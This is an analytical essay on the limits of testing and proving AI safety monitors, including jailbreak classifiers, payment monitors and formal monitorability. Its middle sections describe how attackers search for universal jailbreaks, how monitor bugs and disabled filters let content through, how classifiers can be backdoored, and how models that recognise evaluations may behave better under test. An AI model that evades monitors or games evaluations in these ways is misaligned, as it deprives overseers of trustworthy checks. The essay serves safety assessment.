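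### Inputs that differ from real use

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester measures an accuracy of 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while another measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, and either could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions.

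Weighting helps only if the tester has tried enough inputs of every kind. Suppose the text monitor catches all 10,000 harmful prompts in a test, 9,900 in English and 100 in other languages. If real use has the same mix, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.03%. If half the harmful prompts in real use are in other languages, the bound is about 1.5%, because a monitor that catches everything in English and misses 3% of the rest could still have caught all 10,000.

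Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records don't include that combination, so they contain no failures. A customer whose inputs otherwise match the records, but occasionally include that combination, will see failures. If one harmful prompt in 1,000 put the text monitor into such a mode, its miss rate would be at least 0.001, over three times the bound.

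The input profiles in testing and in use do not have to match exactly. If every set of inputs is at most ε more probable in use than in testing, the miss rate is also at most ε higher in use. In the maintenance example ε is 0.001, so the bound rises to 0.0013. But to claim a failure rate of one in a billion, a developer must show that the two profiles agree to about one part in a billion, and nobody can measure traffic that precisely.

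A tester may not know all of a program's inputs. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a developer who assures assessors that a program does not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switch on a jammer, and the program soon stops working as intended.

### Trials that affect one another

Successive inputs to a monitor with a memory are not independent trials, just as prompts paraphrased from one template are not. Ladkin proposes showing that the software starts every run from the same known state, or leaving out the runs in which it did not. Some nuclear protection systems start from the same state each time because they reset themselves after each use.

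For the payment monitor, one trial is a whole day, provided the monitor really resets at midnight. A log of 10,000 payments over ten days therefore contains at most ten trials. Even if the monitor caught a violation on each of those days, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 26%.

The problem is worse for software that runs continuously. Ladkin considers a customer who wants to rely on an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without failure. A trial would have to run from start-up to shut-down, and the sequence of inputs in between is so long that it will probably never occur again. Ladkin concludes that a valid statistical argument looks close to infeasible. He adds that even a restart does not return Linux to a defined state, because the kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. A monitor that watches an AI agent for weeks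 without restarting presents the same difficulty.

### A judge who makes mistakes

If the judge notices only a fraction s of the misses, a clean record supports a bound of 3/(ns). If the judge overlooks half of them, the text monitor's bound doubles to 0.0006. This calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to overlook any miss. A language model trained on data like the monitor's may overlook exactly the prompts the monitor misses, in which case a clean record shows only that the two agree.

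In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers. These trained monitors read users' messages to the chatbot Claude and its answers, and block help with weapons of mass destruction. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Overall, 0.26% of gradings would have come out differently on a rerun. This did little harm to the contest because most participants resubmitted, but 0.26% is nearly nine times the miss rate that 10,000 clean tests are supposed to rule out.

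A grader can also overcount a monitor's misses. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to attack an earlier version of their classifiers and found that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grading rubric. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

### The monitor tested and the monitor in use

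The version those outsiders attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was partway to being a monitor that always raises an alarm. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate. It blocked over 95% of attacks in automated tests, but the outsiders had not attacked it, so their hours of effort are evidence only about the earlier version.

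Faults in the surrounding software can also defeat a monitor. One report to Sharma and colleagues seemed to describe a completely successful attack, but they found that a bug had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

A monitor may also be off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. In that time, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated some 133 million exchanges. The log would have shown no misses for that period because nothing was being recorded.

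Anthropic later had a language model reread everything those people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This is somewhat reassuring, though the model may have missed things too. If a monitor is off for 1% of demands, its miss rate is at least 1% however well it did in tests, so the bound cannot be lower than that.

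### An opponent who searches

The inputs considered so far have come from people who were not trying to defeat this particular monitor. Suppose one harmful prompt in a billion gets past the text monitor. A tester who tries a million random harmful prompts has a one in a thousand chance of finding one that gets past. At 1,000 harmful prompts a day, the monitor would miss one about every 2,700 years, which is excellent by the standard of statement (b).

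Now suppose an opponent finds the prompt and sends it 100 times a day. The monitor misses every one, and its overall miss rate rises from one in a billion to about 9%. The opponent has deliberately changed the operational profile. Ladkin makes the same point about the maintenance mode, which an insider who knew the combination could use to keep the software out of action almost continually.

Finding the prompt may take far fewer than a billion attempts if the opponent can tell when she is getting closer. A combination lock with nine dials has a billion settings, but a burglar who can hear a click whenever a dial is right needs to try at most 90 positions. The public contest deliberately gave participants this kind of help by using an automatic judge that showed them at once whether an answer counted.

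An opponent who trained the monitor may not need to search for faults. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant faults in it that no efficient test will find.

Against opponents, then, an average over Q is the wrong quantity. Statement (c), which covers every forbidden input, would settle the matter, but it is usually out of reach for a trained classifier. Adversarial testing supports a claim that lies between the two:

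(d) An opponent of a given kind, with a given budget of time, money and access, finds a miss with probability at most ε.

If k such opponents attack the monitor independently and all fail, the rule of three gives ε ≤ 3/k. Each opponent counts as one trial, however many prompts they send. (d) also does not establish how many misses exist, since a monitor may have thousands that are hard to find or one that is easy to find.

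### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Few trained monitors have as long a published record of adversarial testing as Constitutional Classifiers. The testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set. An attack that works on one question is less useful to someone who needs help with every step of a long process.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that the method may overestimate. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the judges required similar detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all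 their reports.

They also sketch what this might mean for a dangerous process with many steps, using a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If the steps were independent, someone would get detailed answers to all of ten steps about 0.6% of the time. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because what works at one step works at the rest.

Because all 183 people failed, the formula for (d) gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a similar person, spending about 26 hours on average, would find a universal jailbreak. The public contest then drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

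The contest's result is consistent with the earlier test. If each person had a 1.6% chance, the upper bound from that test, about five of the 339 participants would be expected to succeed, and only one did. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and the classifiers probably did too. More people tried in the contest than in the earlier test. If each person has a one in 339 chance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is about 95%, and that person can tell the others. According to Anthropic, the contest was harder on the monitors than real use because participants got quick feedback and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in real use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses.

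*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four more versions. It calls an attack "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version and test | Effort | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited participants (Sharma and colleagues) | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | none universal |
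| Public contest (Anthropic) | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | 4 answered all questions, 1 of them universal |
| Previous generation (Cunningham and colleagues) | 695,000 attempts | 13 high-risk, 4 of them universal |
| Classifier that reads answers together with prompts (Cunningham and colleagues) | 226,000 attempts | 2 high-risk, 1 of them universal |
| Two-stage version (Cunningham and colleagues) | 569,000 attempts | 5 high-risk, none universal |
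| Final version (Cunningham and colleagues) | 198,000 attempts, about 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk, none universal |

Successes per thousand attempts fall from 0.019 for the previous generation to 0.005 for the final version, which Cunningham and colleagues present as the most robust they have tested. It may well be the most robust, but these counts are too small to establish that. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. For high-risk attacks, two equally robust versions would produce a difference this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The payments and questions also changed partway through the series.

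The times to success also need careful interpretation. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each to find, according to the people who found them, but this average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing.

The two-stage version has the most instructive record. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but this showed only that the programme's own participants had not found one. Experts outside the programme did, although Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which summarises the results for the final version, grants that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses".

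### Models that recognise a test

If the system being tested is a whole model, it may behave differently because of the test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". Training may have taught a model to be more careful with prompts that look like those in published benchmarks than with other prompts, so the difference in behavior need not involve a plan to deceive anyone.

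Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate p in real use, but recognises each test prompt as a test with probability r and then always behaves well. The tester sees harmful answers at the rate p(1 − r), so if n test prompts produce no harmful answers, the upper bound on p is 3/[n(1 − r)]. With 3,000 such prompts, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises nine in ten.

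The problem is much worse if the model recognises the test suite as a whole, because one clue then reveals that every prompt is a test. If this happens with probability r, the probability of a clean record is r + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ, which never falls below r, however dangerous the model is and however many prompts the tester uses. So if r is 5% or more, the tester cannot reject any value of p at 95% confidence, even after a million clean prompts.

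Measurements show that r is not negligible. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may do better. But these figures measure whether models can tell the two apart when asked, and a model that can may still behave the same in both settings. To find r for a particular evaluation, a tester would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, where the harm she is looking for may be rare and hard to see.

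A monitor that screens prompts one at a time is easier to test under real conditions, because the developer can run it on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final version this way for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Because the queries come from real use, they are a representative sample for measuring false alarms. Measuring the miss rate also requires searching for harmful prompts in the traffic that the monitor let pass.

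### What defenders can reasonably claim

Defenders of adversarial testing can reply that random tests would have done worse. The previous generation's 13 high-risk failures were one in about 53,000 attempts by people who were trying hard to cause them, and such prompts would presumably be far rarer in ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also used the attacks to find out what to repair, which they could not have done with a random sample that contained no misses. They noticed that the old classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, built one that reads them together, and found about half as many high-risk failures per attempt.

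The defenders can also point out that real opponents have limits. Safes are commonly rated by how long they resist a skilled person with specified tools, and a bank doesn't need one that nobody could ever open. Similarly, a company worried about lone amateurs can learn a good deal from the failure of 183 motivated people in Sharma and colleagues' programme, particularly because they knew how the system worked and got faster feedback than an amateur would.

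I think this reply succeeds for claims of type (d), as long as the developer states the kind of opponent and the budget and does not extend the claim beyond them without saying so.

The two-stage version withstood bounty hunters but failed against experts with automated tools. Hours of human effort are also a poor measure of how much searching an opponent can do with a program, because the opponent can run a thousand copies of it overnight. A developer who expects such opponents has to test with the same kind of program and repeat the test when better ones appear.

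## Finite test sets that prove a monitor correct

If statement (c) is true, and the monitor raises an alarm on every forbidden input, even an opponent with unlimited time cannot find a miss. For some monitors, a tester can prove (c) with a finite number of tests. She needs either few enough inputs to try them all or some knowledge of how the monitor works.

### Trying every input

A simplified payment monitor might check one payment at a time and store nothing between payments. Its inputs are the amount, in whole dollars from 0 to 100 million, and the risk level of the receiving account, a whole number from 1 to 10. It must raise an alarm exactly when the amount is at least $1,000 and the risk level is at least 5. At a microsecond per input, a computer can test all of the roughly one billion possible inputs in 17 minutes. If every verdict is right, the monitor has no misses and no false alarms.

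Exhaustive testing proves a monitor correct only if the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, which rules out hidden memory and random numbers. Somebody also has to check a billion verdicts, in practice with a second program, and a programmer who misread the rule may make the same mistake in both programs. The method quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow. If the monitor had to judge payments in pairs, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, and the test would take over 30,000 years.

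### Three tests for a billion inputs

Now suppose the tester has read the code and knows that raising the amount or the risk level never turns off an alarm. Mathematicians call such a monitor monotone. She tries a payment of $1,000 to an account at level 5, and the monitor raises an alarm. Every other forbidden payment has a higher amount, a higher level or both, so this one test proves that the monitor raises an alarm on all of them.

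Two more tests rule out every false alarm. In the first, the monitor raises no alarm on a payment of $999 at level 10. This payment has the highest amount and level of all payments of $999 or less, so a monotone monitor that raised an alarm on any of them would also have raised one here. In the second, the monitor raises no alarm on $100 million at level 4, which rules out false alarms at levels 1 to 4 for the same reason. Every harmless payment falls into at least one of these two groups, so the three tests together show that the monitor is correct on a billion inputs. If we didn't know that the monitor was monotone, they would show this only for the three payments tested.

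Partial knowledge gives results in between.

| What the tester knows about the monitor | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| It has no memory and uses no random numbers | 1,000,000,010 |
| Also, raising the risk level never silences an alarm | 199,999,002 |
| Also, raising the amount never silences an alarm (but nothing about the risk level) | 16 |
| Also, raising either value never silences an alarm | 3 |

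If she knows only how the monitor responds to the amount, she has to test each risk level separately. That takes one test for each of levels 1 to 4 and two for each of levels 5 to 10, one on each side of $1,000. If she knows only how it responds to the risk level, she has to test each of 100 million amounts separately.

This argument depends on the monitor being monotone. A monitor with the same 32-bit fault as before passes all three tests, yet it lets through a payment of $30 million at level 10 because the amount wraps round. The exhaustive test would have found this. The tester therefore has to check the code for anything that could reverse the effect of a larger amount. The tests are still needed because this check does not show that the thresholds are right. A programmer may have typed 10,000 instead of 1,000, or "more than" instead of "at least", and the three tests will catch either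 mistake.

### What a test set assumes

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem concerns test criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a test set is thorough enough, such as "include the three payments above". A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong anywhere, at least one of those test sets exposes a failure.

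If a criterion is both valid and reliable, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it, the program is correct. If the program were wrong on some input, at least one test set satisfying the criterion would expose a failure because the criterion is valid, and all of them would, including the one the tester ran, because it is reliable.

For the 32-bit monitor, the three-payment criterion is valid because a test set that satisfies it may also include a payment of $30 million at level 10, which exposes the failure. It is not reliable, because the three payments alone also satisfy it and expose nothing. The criterion "Try $1 at level 1 and nothing else" is reliable for this monitor but worthless, since it never exposes the failure. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, report a 1980 observation by Weyuker and Ostrand that every criterion has at least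 one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, none of its test sets exposes a failure, so they all agree and the criterion is reliable. It is hard to show that a criterion has both properties.

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no procedure can find a reliable finite test set for every program. A test set is reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program contains one. Such a set always exists, because one input on which the program fails is enough if the program is wrong, and any set will do if it is right. But a procedure that could find one for every program would also decide whether any program is correct, which is impossible in general. The theorem does not rule out procedures that work for particular kinds of program.

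Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, write the missing knowledge into the claim itself:

H + Success(T) ⟹ Correctness.

T is the test set and H is a list of hypotheses about the program. Bernot and colleagues point out that testers usually leave H unstated, although anyone who infers correctness from a finite test set relies on it. Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets, as in the table above. The strongest hypothesis, that the program is correct, requires no tests.

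Much testing relies on two kinds of hypothesis. A uniformity hypothesis assumes that a program that is right on one input in a group is right on all of them. A regularity hypothesis assumes that a program that is right on all inputs up to a certain size is also right on larger ones. For the full payment monitor, which adds up a day's requests, a tester might try every sequence of up to three requests and assume that longer ones work too. If no request can exceed $5,000, this assumption fails for a 32-bit monitor that includes refused requests in its total, because the total wraps round at the 4,295th request for $5,000.

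The person judging the results may also rely on hypotheses. Bernot and colleagues describe a faulty program for a stack, a store of numbers that users add to and remove from only at the top. The program counts how many numbers the user has added since the last removal. When the count is exactly one, it returns how many numbers the stack holds instead of the top number. A tester who compares two stacks by reading and removing their numbers one by one may conclude that they are equal. But if she adds a 0 to each and asks for the top number, one stack returns 0 and the other returns 2. Her comparison assumed that a stack stores only the numbers she can read.

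### Zeros and ones

Sometimes a theorem establishes that a limited set of tests is enough. A sorting network is a circuit that puts numbers in order with a fixed series of comparators, each of which compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A monitor might use one to find the third-highest of 16 risk scores. Sixteen different scores can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but the tester only has to try the 65,536 sequences of zeros and ones, because the 0-1 principle guarantees that a network that sorts all of those will sort any 16 numbers.

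To prove this, suppose the network outputs some number y ahead of a smaller number x. Replace every input that is x or less with 0, and every larger input with 1. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so the comparators move the zeros and ones just as they moved the originals, except possibly when two digits are equal, and swapping equal digits doesn't change the output. The output therefore has a 1 where y was, ahead of a 0 where x was. So a network that fails to sort some list of numbers also fails to sort some list of zeros and ones.

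The proof works only for circuits built entirely from comparators. A program that counts the zeros in its input, writes that many zeros and fills the rest with ones would pass all 65,536 tests, but it could not sort 3, 1, 2.

### Monitors with a memory

A monitor that remembers earlier events has infinitely many possible input sequences, but a finite test set may still be enough to prove it correct if the monitor's memory is small. Suppose a monitor tracks three kinds of event: an AI agent reads a confidential file (r), the agent sends a message outside the company (s), or an operator clears the agent's session (c). The monitor must raise an alarm at every s that follows an r, unless a c has come in between. It needs only two states, "clean" and "exposed". Such a monitor is a finite-state machine, because it has finitely many states, and the current state and the next event determine both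 the verdict and the next state.

A test can try every event in both states and still miss a fault. Suppose the test is the sequence s, c, r, r, s, c, and a programmer has made the monitor return to "clean" after each alarm. The monitor gives the right verdict at every step of this test. But if the agent has read a confidential file and tries to send two messages, the monitor stops the first and lets the second through. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, calls a move to the wrong next state a transfer error, and shows that tests covering every transition can miss such errors.

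Chow's method follows each transition and then checks which state the machine has reached. Here a single s identifies the state, because it causes an alarm in "exposed" and silence in "clean". The method gives five test sequences: ss, cs, rcs, rrs and rss. The faulty monitor fails the last one. If a monitor has at most two states, starts each sequence in "clean" and gives the right verdicts on all five, it is right on every sequence, however long.

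The proviso matters because extra states can behave like the expected ones for a while. If the monitor may have m states where the specification needs n, the tester must insert every possible series of up to m − n events before the final check. In this example, each extra state triples the number of sequences, to 15 for three states and 45 for four. Suppose a monitor counts confidential reads in an 8-bit counter and treats zero as "clean". After 256 reads the counter returns to zero, and the monitor lets the agent send anything. This monitor passes the original five tests. Because it has 256 states, Chow's method would require about 10¹²² sequences to test it, so reading the code would be a better approach.

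Chow was checking designs on paper, so the unknown machine was the correct design, and he relied on human judgment to estimate how many states it had. In three applications he assumed that it had as many states as the design he was checking. A process-control module with five states and four inputs required only 48 sequences, which revealed a subtle error that a test of every transition could have missed. A graphics system required about 400 sequences, which found eight errors, though simpler tests would have found those too. A telephone system required 135 sequences, of which Chow had carefully checked only a few.

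### What a language model offers the tester

A tester cannot try every input to a text monitor built on a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, prompts of exactly 100 tokens. The tester therefore needs a hypothesis about the monitor, and none of the hypotheses above helps much.

Monotonicity would mean that adding words to a prompt never silences an alarm. But a good monitor should not behave like that. "Which mushrooms could kill my husband" sounds like a request for help with murder, until the writer adds "if he picks the wrong ones?" (Designers can build classifiers that are monotone in chosen numerical inputs, which makes them easier to verify, but there is no comparable order for words.)

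Uniformity would mean, for instance, that a misspelling never changes the verdict. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether two questions ask the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" does not change its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reverses it. A language model running on a computer has finitely many states, but far too many for the number to be useful in Chow's method.

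*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (a 1976 technical report) proves that a finite test set can show whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 110 million weights. If each takes up 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power of 3.5 billion possible settings, and the base-2 logarithm is about 3.5 billion. A company could conceivably run that many tests. But the theorem applies only if the correct classifier is also in the set, which means that some setting of BERT's weights must judge every prompt correctly. Nobody knows whether such a setting exists, or which test prompts would distinguish it from all the others.

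### Coverage of neurons

Engineers often measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests have exercised. They may count the statements that the tests execute, the branches they take or the complete paths they follow, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Since 2017, researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

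Full coverage would prove a monitor correct only if the network handled all inputs equally well within each region defined by the coverage measure, an assumption called the uniformity hypothesis. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues against this assumption because adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause errors, occur throughout these regions. A correct answer on one input is therefore little evidence about its neighbours.

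Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on language models. They began with 5,000 inputs that each model classified correctly. On BERT, these inputs activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, 99.9% at the middle one and 83% at the highest. The researchers then altered the inputs until the model misclassified them. So a test set with no failures had complete coverage at the lowest threshold, even though changing a few letters or words in its inputs could make the model fail.

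They also altered inputs in ways that left the model's answer unchanged. Both kinds of altered input usually raised coverage where there was room for it to rise, but the ones that caused errors raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average. The coverage measures were evidently responding to new text, whether or not it caused an error. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones might give different figures, but a larger model would not make the uniformity hypothesis true just by being larger.

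Research on earlier networks supports this. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a more demanding measure, based on how a change in one neuron affects the next layer. Across 200 sets of 1,000 test inputs for an image classifier, sets with a larger share of adversarial images, which cause errors, tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54).

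Coverage measures are more useful for detecting repetition. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, Ren and colleagues found that coverage correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets made by altering a few of them many times. A developer could use this to notice that 10,000 test prompts came from a handful of templates. To get closer to a proof, she would have to distinguish more regions, for example by tracking combinations of neurons. But even 100 on-or-off neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations. Ren and colleagues left out two such measures because the computation they require grows exponentially.

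The developer can still use complete test sets on the ordinary code around the model. If the model's score is a 32-bit number, a computer can try all 4.3 billion values and confirm that the code raises an alarm exactly when the score exceeds the threshold. The code that cuts off an answer after an alarm needs only two states, "sending" and "stopped", so Chow's method applies to it. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a bug let extra tokens through after the classifiers had triggered. A test that sent one more token after an alarm could have revealed it.

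## Proofs for monitors that apply a written rule

When a complete test set would be too large, a proof based on the payment monitor's code can still cover every sequence of requests. But some rules make misses unavoidable, however good the code is, so a developer who wants to prove statement (c) should first check whether the rule is one of them.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending more than $1,000 a day to unapproved accounts. If the agent breaks the rule, a particular payment first takes the day's total over the limit, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property. Any execution that breaks a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and no later steps can repair it.

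In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that safety properties are the only rules that a large class of monitors can enforce. These monitors watch a program's steps and stop the program if its next step would break the rule. They have no information about later steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. They include firewalls and most of the protection mechanisms in operating systems.

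The proof starts from the fact that such a monitor observes only one execution, so whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone. The program may halt at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will correct it. To reject a bad execution at all, the monitor must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

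Rules about the flow of information fail the first condition. Suppose an agent must not reveal a customer's balance to outsiders, and it writes to a supplier, "Let's talk on Tuesday." If the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the balance been below $10,000, the supplier can work out something about the balance. A monitor that sees only the sent message cannot detect this.

The monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, much like the rule about confidential files in the previous section. This stops the leak but also blocks many harmless messages. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always prevents violations of the original one, but the strictest rule permits no execution, so a monitor enforcing it would be like the one described earlier that always raises an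 alarm.

Rules about what must eventually happen fail for a different reason. Suppose the agent must eventually pay every invoice. The agent may still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has gone unpaid, so no finite record shows a violation. If the monitor stopped the agent, the agent would never pay.

A deadline turns this into a safety property, because an invoice that is unpaid after 30 days has permanently broken the rule. The monitor can then detect every violation but can't prevent one, because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine his account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A sensible designer would have the monitor warn a person on day 25.

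Enforcing some safety properties would also require more memory than any computer has. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, and that sum can grow without limit. The payment monitor avoids this problem because it never needs to store a total above $1,000.

### Rules on which a monitor may never reach a verdict

A monitor that only has to give verdicts, not prevent anything, can be of some use for a wider range of rules. Pnueli and Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006 to describe that range. In Bollig's definition, a rule is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some finite continuation would let it give a final verdict of true or false.

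*Monitoring Data Minimisation* gives "Every request is acknowledged" as an example of a rule that is not monitorable. Any finite record can continue in a way that keeps the rule, or it can continue with one request never acknowledged, which breaks it. A monitor for this rule would therefore output "?" for as long as it ran. The invoice rule without a deadline is not monitorable for the same reason.

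A rule can be monitorable even if no monitor can catch every violation of it. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) consider the rule that a failure never occurs and a success eventually does. For a payment agent, this might mean that it never pays an unapproved account and eventually files a tax return. The rule is monitorable because an unapproved payment at any time would show that the agent had broken it. But an agent that pays only approved accounts and never files the return also breaks the rule, and no monitor would ever have grounds to raise an alarm.

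Aceto and colleagues show that a monitor can catch all violations of a rule without false alarms if and only if the rule is a safety property. A developer who wants to prove (c) for the payment agent should therefore split the rule. The ban on unapproved payments is already a safety property, but the tax return requirement needs a deadline to become one.

Researchers also use "monitorable" in two senses. Pnueli and Zaks defined it relative to a particular record of events. Some later writers require that a verdict remain possible after every record, while others require this only after some record. Suppose the rule is that a manager must approve the agent before its first payment, or else the agent must go on filing reports forever. If the manager approves first, the monitor can give the verdict "true" at once. If the payment comes first, no later event can allow the monitor to reach a verdict.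 The rule is monitorable only in the weaker sense, so a developer who reads that a tool accepts "monitorable" rules should find out which sense its makers mean.

For many rules, an algorithm can decide whether the rule is monitorable. Bollig proves this for systems with finitely many states and rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Rules about exact times can be harder. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) explains that for several expressive timed notations, no algorithm can always give the verdict at the earliest possible moment. It would sometimes have to recognise, before the first event, that every possible execution satisfies the rule, which no algorithm can do in general. The paper therefore studies monitors whose verdicts are always right but may come later than necessary, which is acceptable for an audit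 but not for a payment monitor.

### Predicting what a program will do

No inspection method can determine for every program whether it would ever break the payment rule, so a company that prefers to inspect agents' programs before running them cannot always reject exactly the ones that would. Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can answer a question about program behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

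The proof shows that such a method could be used to solve a problem known to be unsolvable. For any program P that makes no payments, we can write a new program that first runs P and then sends $2,000 to an unapproved account. The new program breaks the rule if and only if P eventually finishes, so we could use the method to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

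The theorem is strictly about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an inspector could in principle follow a program until it finished or repeated a state, but there are far too many states for this to help.

In 1987 Cohen published a similar argument about computer viruses. Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. A virus writer can put a copy of it into a program that runs the detector on its own code. The program does nothing if the detector labels it a virus and spreads if the detector labels it harmless, so the detector is wrong either way.

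If the detector calls Cohen's program a virus, it raises a false alarm, and if it calls the program harmless, it misses a virus. The argument therefore rules out only a detector that never makes either error. A detector could still catch every virus if it were allowed to raise false alarms. For example, an inspector of payment programs could reject every program containing an instruction that might pay an unapproved account, even if the program would never reach that instruction. The inspector would reject many harmless programs, but it would let no harmful ones through as long as it recognised every such instruction.

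The other way around the problem is to judge each action when the program attempts it. The payment monitor then does not have to work out whether P will finish. If P does finish, the monitor receives a request for $2,000 and blocks it, which takes one addition and one comparison. The disadvantage is that by the time the monitor acts, the agent may have half completed a task that it would have been better not to start.

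A text monitor that reads prompts has to predict whether the answer will be harmful, because it decides whether to let a prompt through before the chatbot answers. In 2025 Ball and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably distinguish prompts that produce harmful answers from harmless prompts.

These theorems show that no single method works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is correct. A developer can avoid the hard cases by choosing a simple rule and writing simple code for it.

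### The payment monitor, proved correct

Let s be the total that the monitor has allowed so far today, in dollars, and let a be the amount of the next transfer to an unapproved account. The monitor allows the transfer only if

s + a ≤ 1000,

and then replaces s with s + a. Otherwise it raises an alarm, refuses the transfer and leaves s unchanged. We want to prove that s ≤ 1000 at all times.

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. At the start of the day s is 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after some number of requests, and another request arrives. If the monitor allows the transfer, the new total is s + a, which is at most 1000 because the monitor allows a transfer only under that condition. If it refuses, the total is still s, which was at most 1000. The claim therefore holds after the next request too, and so after any number of requests.

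An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. This proof covers any number of requests in a day and doesn't depend on which requests anyone has tested. It would fail for the monitor M′ from the first section, because somewhere the code of M′ must allow a transfer without the usual check, and the induction fails at that step.

The monitor also raises no false alarms, since it refuses a transfer only when allowing it would take the total over $1,000.

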